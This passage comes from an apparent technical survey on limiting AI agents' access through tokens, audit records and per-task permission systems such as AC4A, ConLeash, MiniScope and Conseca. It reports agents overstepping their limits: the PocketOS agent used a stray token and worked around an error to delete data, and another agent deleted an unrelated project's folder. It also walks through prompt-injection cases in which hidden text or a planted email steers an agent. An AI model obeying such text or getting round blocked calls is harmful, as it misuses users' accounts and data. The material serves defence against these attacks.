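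Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard method for comparing two grants, because the meaning of an action depends on the service. Permission to write includes permission to read in some services but not in others. A request to pass on "read" from a grant that contains only "write" is therefore a reduction in some services and an expansion in others, so the authorization server needs separate rules for each service.

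The subset rule also means that an agent coordinating others must hold every permission it might pass on, including many it never uses itself. This makes it the most valuable agent to compromise. The company could instead have the user's authorization server grant access to each specialist agent directly. The coordinator would then need very little access, but someone would have to predict which specialists the task required.

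### Expiry and withdrawal

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use one. In Jones and colleagues' examples, one token lasts a minute and another an hour. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had expired soon after its original use, the agent could not have used it. According to @IT, NIST also points to DPoP, a method that requires the sender to prove possession of a matching secret key, which reduces the risk of someone else using a stolen token.

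Short token lifetimes protect much less against an attacker who steers the agent during its task, because the agent has a valid token then. Even a one-minute lifetime would have left ample time for the PocketOS deletion.

An agent that works overnight will outlast its access token, so its program may hold a refresh token to obtain new ones. The Agentic AI Foundation expects refresh tokens to matter more as agents keep working long after the user has gone. A refresh token is also more valuable to a thief than an access token. The company can reduce the risk by keeping the refresh token in a part of the program that the model can't read, and by setting a date after which the user must sign in again.

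Withdrawing access early is harder than letting it expire. Under RFC 8693, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the first does not automatically cancel the second. An agent that exchanges a one-hour token after 59 minutes for another one-hour token could keep its access until 119 minutes after the first was issued, and a further exchange could extend it again. An authorization server can prevent these extensions by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. Even then, a copy of a token already in use may work until it expires, unless the service receiving it checks with the authorization server that it is still valid.

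Ibrahim and Li's approach avoids part of the delay because the service checks the current delegation on every request. Once an administrator deletes the delegation, the next check fails, unless the service is relying on a saved answer. But each call then depends on a lookup, and agents can make many calls.

Withdrawing access during a task makes the agent's next call fail, but it does not reverse calls that have already succeeded. An MCP server must answer an invalid or expired token with an HTTP 401 error. If the account manager withdraws access after the agent has sent the reply, the customer has the brochure but the database has no note of it. The program around the model should then stop the task and report which steps are complete. If it just returns the error to the model, the model may look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did.

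### What a record has to contain

A token with both identities shows whose access the agent used, but not whether the person wanted the action. If the customer's hidden text had led the agent to open a contract, the drive's log would correctly list the account manager and her agent, even though she never asked for the contract. To find out who authorised an action, an investigator also needs to know what task the agent was given and which rule allowed the call.

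| Part of the record | Entry for the reply to the customer |
|---|---|
| Person | The account manager |
| Agent | The mail agent, with an identifier for this running copy |
| Earlier agents | None |
| Task | Answer the enquiry, attach the brochure, log the reply |
| Permission | Send mail to this customer with this attachment, and who granted it |
| Call | Send, with the actual recipient and attachment |
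| Decision | Allowed, with the time |
| Approval | Who approved it, or that no approval was required |

Refused calls belong in the record too, because a series of them may be the first sign that someone is steering the agent.

The agent should not be able to edit these records, and NIST's principles call for a tamper-evident trail. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, recommends relying on the log kept by the system that received the call and treating the agent's account only as a claim. It also argues for keeping logs long enough, citing a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police and that went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the logs from the day the tip was sent.

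Good records don't move responsibility from the company to the agent. South and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot had told a customer, although the airline had argued otherwise. Records are more useful for establishing what happened inside the company, such as whether the employee gave a bad instruction or an administrator gave the agent too much access.

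### Software that knows only user accounts

Many older systems accept only a username and password, with no field for a second identity. Red Hat uses the term "last mile" problem for translating an agent's token into a credential that such a system accepts. If the customer database is one of these systems, the company still has several alternatives to giving the agent the account manager's password.

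The company can create a separate database account for the agent that can read records and add notes but not delete anything. If the database can't limit an account to certain customers, the company can place a small program, called a gateway, in front of the database. The gateway holds the password, receives the agent's token, applies the intersection rule and makes only the calls that pass. The database's log then records the agent's account, while the gateway's log records that the agent was acting for the account manager. An investigator can match the two if the gateway adds a reference number to each note. The arrangement fails if the agent can reach the database by another route, and anyone who takes over the gateway gets all the access its password allows.

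Some software can only be used through its on-screen interface, so the agent has to work in a logged-in session. The company can run that session on an isolated machine with a restricted account and close it when the task ends. According to @IT, NIST recommends strict sandboxes for agents that run on an employee's own computer under her account. A sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can reach from that computer, but not what it can do inside the customer database once it has logged in, so the restricted account is still necessary.

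## Dividing access into separate actions

A separate identity and a short-lived token do little to limit an agent if the smallest permission the token can carry is "use email". Designers can divide access by application, tool, action, the arguments of a call, or the consequences of what the agent does. Finer divisions give a hijacked agent less to misuse, but someone has to write the extra rules and keep them correct.

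### Email at five levels of detail

Suppose hidden text in the customer's enquiry has taken control of the account manager's agent. What the agent can do next depends on how the company has divided its access to her mail.

| Unit | Example permission | What the hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Use the mailbox | Read every message, send anything to anyone, delete the archive |
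| Tool | Use the search tool and the send tool | Read every message and send anything to anyone, but delete nothing |
| Action | Read and draft | Read every message and copy its contents into a draft, which the account manager might send without checking |
| Argument | Read this thread; send only to this customer, with only the brochure attached | Write something false or indiscreet in the body of the reply |
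| Consequence | Ask before anything leaves the company | Mail confidential files to the wrong colleagues, or delete messages |

An agent that can read every message in a mailbox may also be able to take over accounts on other online services, because many of them send password-reset links by email.

Programs that connect agents to MCP tools usually ask for permission tool by tool. Li and colleagues describe a typical prompt, which offers "Allow" or "Always Allow" for a named tool such as `send_email_with_attachment`, whatever the recipient or attachment. Some programs let the user tie an "Always Allow" rule to a project folder, but the folder only determines when the rule applies. A search tool approved for work in the sales folder can still search the user's whole home directory. What a tool-level permission covers also depends on how the developer grouped functions into tools. If one file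 tool can both list and delete files, a user who approves it for listing has also approved deletion.

Gmail's OAuth scopes don't fully separate reading, drafting, sending and deleting mail. According to a reference table from Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, the scope for writing drafts (`gmail.compose`) also permits sending, as does the scope for changing or deleting messages (`gmail.modify`). Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible, but one of the scopes it recommends for most uses covers both managing drafts and sending email.

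No Gmail scope lets an agent draft emails without also letting it send them. A company that wants a person to do the sending has to put a gateway in front of Gmail that offers the agent only a drafting function. Gmail does separate moving a message to the bin from erasing it permanently. The `gmail.modify` scope allows the first, but the second requires a wider scope. With `gmail.modify`, Summer Yue's agent could not have permanently erased her messages, but it could have sent mail from her account.

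A rule about arguments that limits only the recipient would not help the account manager, because the customer who planted the text is also the permitted recipient. The rule has to limit the recipient and the attachment together. She also needs to limit what the agent can read, since it could otherwise paste a contract into the body of the reply. The body is an argument too, but no simple rule can distinguish a helpful answer from one that leaks part of a contract.

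Such limits can also be recorded correctly but not enforced by the service. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records both restrictions but then issues a credential that allows the agent to send mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and will deliver any message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang propose including the restrictions in the service's own checks or enforcing them before the request reaches the service.

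A single rule based on an action's consequences can cover several tools. "Ask before anything leaves the company" can apply to an email, a shared link and a chat message, and the account manager can understand it without knowing any tool's name. But the software still has to inspect the arguments, because whether an email leaves the company depends on the recipient's address. A rule that nothing may ever leave the company would block this task, because the reply has to go outside it.

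### AC4A's trees of resources

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a system that attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar can have years at the top, months below them and days below those. A permission pairs a position in the tree with an action:

`Year(2026)::Month(June)`, read

This permits the agent to read everything in June 2026, because permission for one level covers all the levels below it. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers January in every year. A mail provider could build a similar tree of customers and threads, so the account manager could allow her agent to read one thread or everything from one customer.

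The application's developer also supplies two functions. A permission function takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. A difference function compares a needed resource with a granted one and returns whatever the grant does not cover:

difference(*Need*, *Have*) → *Remaining*

When the agent makes a call, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts the agent's grants for the same action one at a time. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Suppose the agent has permission to read January's events and asks for events from 1 January to 15 February. If the permission function works in whole months, the call needs permission for both January and February. Subtracting January leaves February, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that permission for February is missing.

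Rounding up to whole months keeps the function simple but can block legitimate work. An agent with permission for exactly those 46 days would also fail the check, because the function would require all of February. The difference function may likewise leave too much in the remainder, which causes an unnecessary refusal, but it must never remove something the user hasn't granted.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a flight booking using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June, the agent could not read July or create an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user added permission to create a booking for that flight, and it needed another permission to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for an agent that called the services directly and for one that used a browser,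 where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page before the agent could see them. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and measured no error rates, so the demonstration shows the design can work but not how often it would fail.

AC4A accepts whatever the permission function returns. Its sample function for a calendar chooses the action from words in the call's name. Names containing "reserve", "create" or "add" need create permission, those containing "update", "edit" or "modify" need write permission, and all others need only read permission. A call named `delete_event` would therefore need only read permission. The function is only an illustration, but a developer could easily make the same mistake in a real one, and AC4A could not detect it. Michael and Roesner don't count AC4A's enforcement as deterministic, since the functions come from outside developers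 who may use a language model inside them.

### How ConLeash draws a boundary

AC4A needs a separate description of every application. Li and colleagues' program, ConLeash, instead describes every call by the same four properties, whatever tool the agent is using. It runs on the user's side of an MCP connection and handles each call as follows:

1. A language model translates the call into a boundary, written ⟨*l*ᵢ, *l*ₒ, *τ*, *E*⟩. These are the location the input comes from, the location the output goes to, the sensitivity of the data, and the effects of the call, such as reading, writing or deleting.
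2. Ordinary code checks the boundary against the user's fixed prohibitions, such as "never send files outside the project folder to external recipients". It blocks the call if it breaks one.
3. The code then compares the boundary with those the user has already approved. If the call falls inside one of them, it runs without a prompt.
4. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user. It offers permissions of different widths, such as this file or everything in its folder, and saves a lasting choice as a rule for later calls.

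To decide whether one boundary lies inside another, ConLeash needs an ordering. The symbol ⊑ means "is no wider than". For locations, the order is:

exact ⊑ parent ⊑ local

intnet ⊑ extnet

Here "exact" is one file, "parent" is its folder and "local" is the user's whole disk. "Intnet" is the internal network and "extnet" the public internet. A further location, "ctxt", is the agent's own working context, which ConLeash compares only with itself. Data are "tainted" if they come from a place the user has marked as sensitive or from earlier operations on such data, and "untainted" otherwise. A boundary *φ* lies inside an approved boundary *φ*′ only if all four parts fit:

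*φ* ⊑ *φ*′ exactly when *l*ᵢ ⊑ *l*ᵢ′, *l*ₒ ⊑ *l*ₒ′, *τ* ⊆ *τ*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′

Suppose the account manager has allowed her agent to read files in the sales folder. The agent then tries to open the brochure, search her whole disk, and send the brochure to the customer.

| Part | Approved | Open the brochure | Search the whole disk | Send the brochure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | parent | exact | **local** | exact |
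| Output | ctxt | ctxt | ctxt | **extnet** |
| Sensitivity | {untainted} | {untainted} | {untainted} | {untainted} |
| Effects | {read} | {read} | {read} | **{write}** |
| Result | | Runs | Asks | Asks |

The bold entries fall outside the approved boundary. Opening the brochure is allowed because the file is in the approved folder and the other three parts match. The search fails on one part because it covers the whole disk instead of one folder. Sending the brochure fails on two parts.

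If several saved rules cover a call, ConLeash follows the narrowest. If equally narrow rules conflict, it asks the user.

These labels are still coarse. The sales folder and the personnel folder can both be "parent", and every outside recipient is "extnet", whether it is the customer or a competitor. ConLeash therefore adds patterns to the rules, such as a folder path, and these provide much of the precision that matters to the account manager.

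### How well ConLeash worked

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 traces, recorded sequences of 2 to 19 tool calls. It allowed 98.3% of benign calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of escalations, meaning calls that went beyond what the user had approved or broke a fixed prohibition. It flagged every call that crossed an approved boundary. The misses came from prohibitions it couldn't express. For example, its language couldn't distinguish internal from external email domains, so it couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events".

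The same team built the benchmark, ConsentBench. A language model wrote the traces from the tool descriptions of 13 real MCP servers, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers produced the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's decision procedure. The benchmark therefore tests how reliably ConLeash applies its own definition of a boundary, but not whether users would put the boundaries in the same places.

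Errors add up over a long task. In traces that used several servers, ConLeash decided 95.7% of individual steps correctly but got every step right in only 82.6% of the traces. Some errors were unnecessary prompts, which arose when the language model labelled a later call to a tool more strictly than the call the user had approved.

The language model also slows the agent down. The overhead of 8.2 milliseconds per call that Li and colleagues report covers only the rule check. Translating each call into a boundary takes another 4.69 seconds, or about 28 seconds over the account manager's six calls. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and saving the translations in advance would remove most of the delay.

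The researchers also collected 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies, with 1,435 tool calls. They labelled 291 of these calls as boundary crossings, and ConLeash detected 278. "Always Allow" detected none, by design. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model judges the risk of each call, stopped six. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while ConLeash checks for ones the user hasn't approved. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another project, and the automatic mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation.

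This test is stronger than the benchmark because the calls came from developers' normal work. But the researchers again applied their own definition of a crossing, and they don't report how many unnecessary prompts ConLeash would have raised in these sessions. Even with no false alarms, the 291 crossings would mean about six prompts per session, many of which could be for harmless work in a new folder.

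### Sorting tools by consequence

ConLeash defines permissions in terms of files and networks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tried rules based on consequences that people without a technical background would recognise, such as spending money, sending information or deleting something. A rule like "never delete" can stop a tool only after that tool has been identified as one that deletes.

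Yan chose 120 tools from a collection of 538, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled the kinds of action each tool could perform, based on its name, description and expected arguments. They agreed closely (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yan then compared four automatic methods with the human labels, counting both exact matches, which required the full set of action labels, and main-action matches, which allowed missing or extra secondary labels.

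| Method | Exact match | Main-action match |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with written definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| OAuth-style scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |

The OAuth-style method assigned each tool a broad level of read, write or admin access, then gave it all the action labels for that level. These labels usually included the tool's main action but rarely matched its full set of actions. A broad scope can correctly indicate that a tool changes something without showing whether it edits a message or deletes it.

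The language model's 72.5% is slightly too high, because Yan used 20 of the tools to refine its instructions. On the other 100 it matched 69.0%. Yan also used the model's labels to simulate a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model had low confidence reduced the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%. Most of the mistakes remained because the model was confident about them. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, it gave five of them different action labels from one run to another.

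Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. That seems right, especially since the test did not include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. The error rate is probably higher than it would be for everyday tools, because the tested tools were chosen to be difficult. Still, Yan's test is a better guide than ConsentBench to how often a model misjudges what a tool does, because it uses human labels. A company with a few dozen tools could have the model draft the labels and a person check each one before any rule depends on it.

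Even correct labels would be too coarse for some rules. Yan's model doesn't receive the arguments of a call, so it gives the mail tool the same labels for every message and can't distinguish a reply to the customer from a note to a colleague.

### More rules to write, understand and maintain

Fine rules depend on descriptions that someone has to write, which Sharma and Grossman regard as the most significant practical limitation of AC4A. They described Outlook Calendar's web page without Microsoft's help, so a company need not wait for the supplier to do it. But an outsider's description can stop working when the supplier changes the page. Theirs finds the calendar by a class name, `ZlutZ`, that appears to be machine-generated. AC4A hides only the parts of a page that match an entry in the description, so if Microsoft changed the name, AC4A would show the calendar to the agent without warning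 anyone.

Direct calls can fail more safely. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's rule, a developer can make the permission function require very broad access for any call it doesn't recognise, so that forgetting to list a call blocks the agent from making it.

Tools also change after someone has approved them. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and arguments. Every existing rule still matches the tool, but the agent discloses data the user never agreed to share. To catch this, the company has to review what its tools do whenever their suppliers update them, and finer rules give it more to review.

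Users can lose track of overlapping permissions. In AC4A, the account manager might let her agent read October and later let it read all of 2026. If she then withdraws the October permission, the agent can still read October under the wider one. AC4A can warn her that a new permission is redundant if she has already granted a wider one. Here she granted the narrower one first, so AC4A keeps both and leaves her to manage the overlap.

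Some useful distinctions don't fit these systems. ConLeash can't express "allow for today". AC4A can't compare amounts, so a $200 purchase limit would need its own position in the resource tree. A designer can add more terms to either system, but users then have more to learn.

Many researchers try to spare users this work. Michael and Roesner found that 12 of the 21 systems they surveyed reduced the need for users to specify permissions directly, for instance by accepting plain language or predicting the rules. Of these 12, five also enforced the rules deterministically and two defined them formally, but none did both.

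### When to split a permission

Each division has a drawback, so a designer needs a reason to make it. A practical test is whether she would choose different settings (allow, ask or never) for two actions that the same permission covers. If not, one rule is enough.

The designer of the account manager's agent might allow drafting but want a person to approve sending, so the two need separate permissions. She probably has no reason to separate reading the text of the customer's message from reading its attachments. AC4A's conventional "write" permission is too broad for many calendars because it covers both changing and deleting events. An agent that may move Tuesday's meeting can also delete everything else on Tuesday. AC4A lets an application define "delete" as a separate action, and these calendar applications should do so.

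Yan's "spend money" category is too broad for a single rule. In a scripted day that Yan wrote for a user study, it covered both a ride to the airport that the user had requested and a $25 lounge pass that she had not. Allowing the category would permit the lounge pass, while forbidding it would block the ride. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. An amount limit would work badly here because the lounge pass is cheap, but a rule naming the ride company would separate the two purchases. Both actions in Yan's "private information" category went beyond the task, so a single "never" rule would have stopped both without blocking anything useful.

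The designer should apply the test to everything the permission allows, including actions she doesn't expect the agent to take, because an attacker can choose the least expected one. Permission to read mail, for example, covers password-reset links as well as the customer's thread. She would allow the agent to read the thread but never a reset link, so she should split the permission, even though no ordinary task would lead the agent to the reset messages.

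Dividing access into separate actions works only if the software that checks the agent's calls can tell those actions apart. A rule that limits the agent to one email thread is easy to check if the mail service gives every thread an identifier. A rule against reading password reset links is harder to check, because the software would have to recognise them by sender or wording and could miss some. If the software can't reliably distinguish two actions, the designer has to set one permission for both, and the stricter option is safer when the harm would be hard to undo.

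## Working out which permissions a task needs

After a company divides access into separate permissions, a person or a system still has to pick the few that a given task needs. The account manager's request states only a goal, not the permissions it requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, "summarize and send the report", for which a grant also has to specify which report, which recipients and when the access ends.

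An administrator can set permissions in advance for a whole role, or the user can select them. A model can predict the necessary permissions from the wording of the task. If the agent has already planned its calls, a solver can calculate the smallest set of permissions that covers them.

### Fixed roles and the user's own selection

A role ceiling is the widest set of permissions that any agent working for a given department or job may hold. An administrator writes it before any task arrives, so nothing in a customer's email can change it. But it has to cover everything the department does. A sales ceiling would let the account manager's agent read every customer's record, because each record will be needed for some sales task.

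For a task that recurs, a person can write a narrower grant once and reuse it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) used such grants in its experiments. For each task, its researchers reviewed a list of permitted actions and resources, which the model could not write or widen. A sales department that answers dozens of enquiries a week could spare the time to prepare a grant for "answer an enquiry with a brochure", but nobody will prepare one for a job that comes up once.

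The account manager knows what she wants done, but not which calls or scopes the task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people connect Gmail or Slack to ChatGPT or Claude, they approve a set of permissions that the vendor chose beforehand. People who build their own agents can choose the permissions themselves, but the settings are complicated and many people grant every permission. Of the systems Michael and Roesner surveyed, six let users write rules in plain language, and five predict the rules from the request or from what the agent is doing.

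### MiniScope's smallest sufficient set

MiniScope, a program by Zhu and colleagues, takes the calls the agent plans to make and works out which OAuth scopes cover them with the least excess permission.

MiniScope first arranges each service's scopes in a hierarchy, using the service's public documentation. The documentation lists which scopes each method accepts, where a method is one operation the service offers to other programs. If scope B authorises everything scope A does and more, MiniScope places A below B.

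Taking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give too much access, because a call may work with several scopes on different branches. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 methods. MiniScope therefore chooses all the scopes together, with an integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear conditions when the variables must be whole numbers. Each scope *v* has a variable *x*ᵥ, which is 1 if MiniScope grants the scope and 0 if it doesn't. Its cost is the number of methods it authorises. The program minimises

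Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on condition that every planned call has at least one granted scope that authorises it.

Suppose a mail service has ten methods and four scopes, and the account manager's agent plans to search the mailbox, open the enquiry and send a reply.

| Scope | Methods it authorises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.full` | All ten, including delete | 10 |
| `mail.read` | Search, open, download attachment, list threads | 4 |
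| `mail.index` | Search, list folders, read settings | 3 |
| `mail.send` | Send | 1 |

MiniScope would minimise 10*x*(full) + 4*x*(read) + 3*x*(index) + *x*(send), subject to three conditions:

- Search: *x*(full) + *x*(read) + *x*(index) ≥ 1
- Open: *x*(full) + *x*(read) ≥ 1
- Send: *x*(full) + *x*(send) ≥ 1

Granting `mail.read` and `mail.send` gives the lowest total, 5. Full access would total 10. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would add `mail.index` for the search, which raises the total to 8 and lets the agent list folders and read settings, which the task doesn't require.

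When a later step needs more access, MiniScope recalculates the required permissions but keeps the earlier grants, so the permissions an agent ends up with depend on how far ahead it plans. If an agent plans one step at a time, as agents often do, it first gets `mail.index` for the search. When the agent then needs to open the message, MiniScope adds `mail.read`, which would have covered both calls by itself.

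MiniScope also measures a scope's breadth by the number of methods it authorises, ignoring how much data each method reaches. Google's scope for reading public calendar events authorises more methods than its general scope for reading events, so MiniScope treats the public scope as broader. For a call that works with either, the solver would pick the general scope, which also reaches private events. Developers can substitute another measure, but someone then has to decide how much worse it is to read a private event than to list a few more calendars.

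### How MiniScope compared with language models

Zhu and colleagues wrote synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and tested whether five language models could find the smallest sufficient set of scopes, as the solver does. Each model received the planned calls and the scopes that each call accepts. The three proprietary models found the smallest set for 70–83% of requests, and the two open models did so for 20–34%. The proprietary models mostly granted enough access to finish the task, but often granted more than necessary. GPT-5's grants authorised 3–12% more methods than the solver's, depending on the type of task, while those of the open model Qwen 3 authorised up to 2.19 times as many as the solver's.

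A model could at best match the solver, whose answer is the smallest by definition. Newer models would probably come closer, but ordinary code gives the exact answer faster, so there is little reason to use a model for this step. For tasks that spanned several applications, an agent took 4.9 seconds without permission checks, 5.2 with MiniScope and 20.5 with GPT-5 choosing the scopes, not counting the time a user would take to respond.

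Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to compare the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the actions the connectors offered, and found six connectors that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It could have modified and deleted mail, although its interface advertised only reading. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope that allowed it to change and delete files. A vendor can run this check on its own connectors before release without predicting any user's task.

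For an individual task, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan, even though it treats the agent that wrote the plan as untrusted. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction for the agent to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver includes deletion in the smallest set, and MiniScope asks the user for full access to her Gmail. She has to notice that her task didn't require this. If she had chosen "Always allow" for full access in an earlier session, she would not have seen a request.

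In a simulated three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required users to confirm access for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. With MiniScope, a language model playing the user had to give about a quarter as many confirmations as when it had to permit each method separately.

Because permissions are granted to match the agent's plan, an agent that plans to use less access will receive less. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small open model with rewards for finishing a task and penalties for using more authority than the task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. The 98.5% came from the best of three training runs, and the other two reached only about 86% on the smaller set of tasks used to choose between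 them. They present the training as an addition to permission checks, since a well-trained agent can still be compromised.

### Conseca's policy for each task

A scope cannot limit the arguments of a call, so even MiniScope's best answer lets the account manager's agent write to anyone. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google system that sets limits on arguments for each task. It gives a language model the user's request, the tools' documentation and context the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' addresses. The model writes a policy stating whether the agent may use each tool, what the arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy.

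In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The policy forbids deletion and allows the agent to send mail only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with the word "urgent" in the subject. This is much narrower than permission to "send email", but a rule that looks sensible can still block a reply the task requires. A reply to an urgent message with the subject "Server down" would fail the check unless the agent rewrote the subject.

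The model that writes the policy never reads incoming mail, because an outsider could use an email to obtain a wider policy. The customer's hidden text can still mislead the agent, but the limits are set before the agent opens the message. This also means Conseca can't tailor the policy to the email's contents. The policy for the account manager's task couldn't specify which product the customer had asked about, so it might allow any file with "brochure" in its name, including the misnamed internal price list.

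Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca struggles with requests such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", where the permitted actions depend on text that Conseca must not trust. OAuth has a related limitation. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), scopes cannot express a value that has to come from another server, such as "the address our customer database holds for this person", however finely they are defined.

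Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks, five times each. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. It completed none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They then planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even during unrelated tasks. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

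The researchers call these results preliminary. They wrote the tasks themselves, tried one planted message and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. Still, the two lost tasks illustrate a common problem. Conseca sometimes refused steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the agent failed to find another way.

### Noyan's classifier

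Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) has the most detailed measurement of how well the permissions to grant can be predicted from the task alone. It uses 600 synthetic office tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the smallest set of permissions it needs, drawn from 15 that include `database_read` and `email_send_external`.

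Noyan weights a permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. There are four high-risk permissions, eight medium and three low, so an agent that holds them all scores

4×3 + 8×2 + 3×1 = 31

Noyan gives each department a role ceiling, from 16 points in Legal and Compliance to 26 in Engineering and Security. Customer Success, the department closest to the account manager's, has 21. On average over the test tasks, the ceilings remove 8.65 of the 31 total points, or 27.9%, and leave 22.35.

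The second layer is a classifier that reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each of the 15 permissions. Noyan built it from RoBERTa-large, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with 355 million parameters. He trained it on 500 of the tasks, which took about 14 minutes, and tested it on the other 100. The software grants a permission only if the estimate passes a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. The recommended thresholds are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, from highest risk to lowest. The combined system grants only the permissions that the department's ceiling allows and the classifier predicts the task will need.

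| Method | Points removed | Points left | Share of 31 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 4.89 | 84.2% |
| Both | 26.15 | 4.85 | 84.4% |

Few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions, so the role ceiling is a fairer starting point than 31 points. The classifier removes 17.50 of the 22.35 points that the ceilings leave, or 78.3%. This is still a large reduction, and it supports Noyan's main argument that an agent's task is already written down when the work begins, so software can set the agent's access to match, which would be impractical for an employee.

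### What the removal score leaves out

The score counts every permission removed, including ones the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. For example, in the last row of the table, adding the role ceiling to the classifier removes another 0.04 points per task. This comes from two of the 100 tasks, and in both the ceiling removed a permission that the classifier had correctly granted.

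The combined system withheld at least one needed permission on 23% of tasks. At that rate, if the account manager gave her agent 20 tasks a day, four or five of them would stop or require her to grant more access. The test had only 100 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 16% to 32%.

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for use in a company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and precision should be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of a permission's grants that the tasks needed, averaged over the permissions. Noyan reports that no setting met both conditions. That result should count for more than the 84.4% when a company decides whether to let the classifier block anything.

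Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a description of the permissions and six examples. The table shows four of the six threshold settings. "Excess" is the average number of risk points granted to a task that didn't need them, before the role ceiling applies.

| Thresholds (high, medium, low risk) | RoBERTa excess | RoBERTa under-grants | RoBERTa precision | Haiku excess | Haiku under-grants | Haiku precision |
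|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 0.897 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

At the recommended thresholds, switching from RoBERTa to Haiku would leave seven fewer tasks in 100 with an under-grant. It would also add 38 points of excess access across those 100 tasks, equivalent to about 13 unneeded high-risk permissions. Noyan prefers RoBERTa for a security gate because an under-grant gives an attacker nothing. That is true of the task itself, but people whose agents keep stopping may ask for a broad standing grant or turn the gate off. A missing permission obstructs the work every time, while an unneeded one does harm only if the agent goes wrong while holding it.

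The frontier model that Noyan describes the small classifier as matching is Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, from October 2025. The comparison therefore can't show how well the best current models would do. RoBERTa does have practical advantages, because a company can run it on its own computers and nobody else can change its behaviour with an update. Noyan also compared the six threshold settings on the same 100 tasks used for the results, so the recommended setting may look slightly better than it would on new tasks.

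Other researchers have found the same two errors, at different rates. In AuthBench, a test described in *DelegationBench* (2026), coding agents write minimal file permissions and are scored on whether these are sufficient and whether they are tight. According to Tu and Tu, even frontier models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks didn't need. *CAPMAS* (2026) reports a better result for a small text encoder, which found exactly the right permissions for about 91% of synthetic requests in 17 milliseconds. Each of its permissions corresponds to a single operation on a server, which a request may describe almost word for word. That would make the right permissions easier to predict than in Noyan's case.

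### Whether the labels are too coarse

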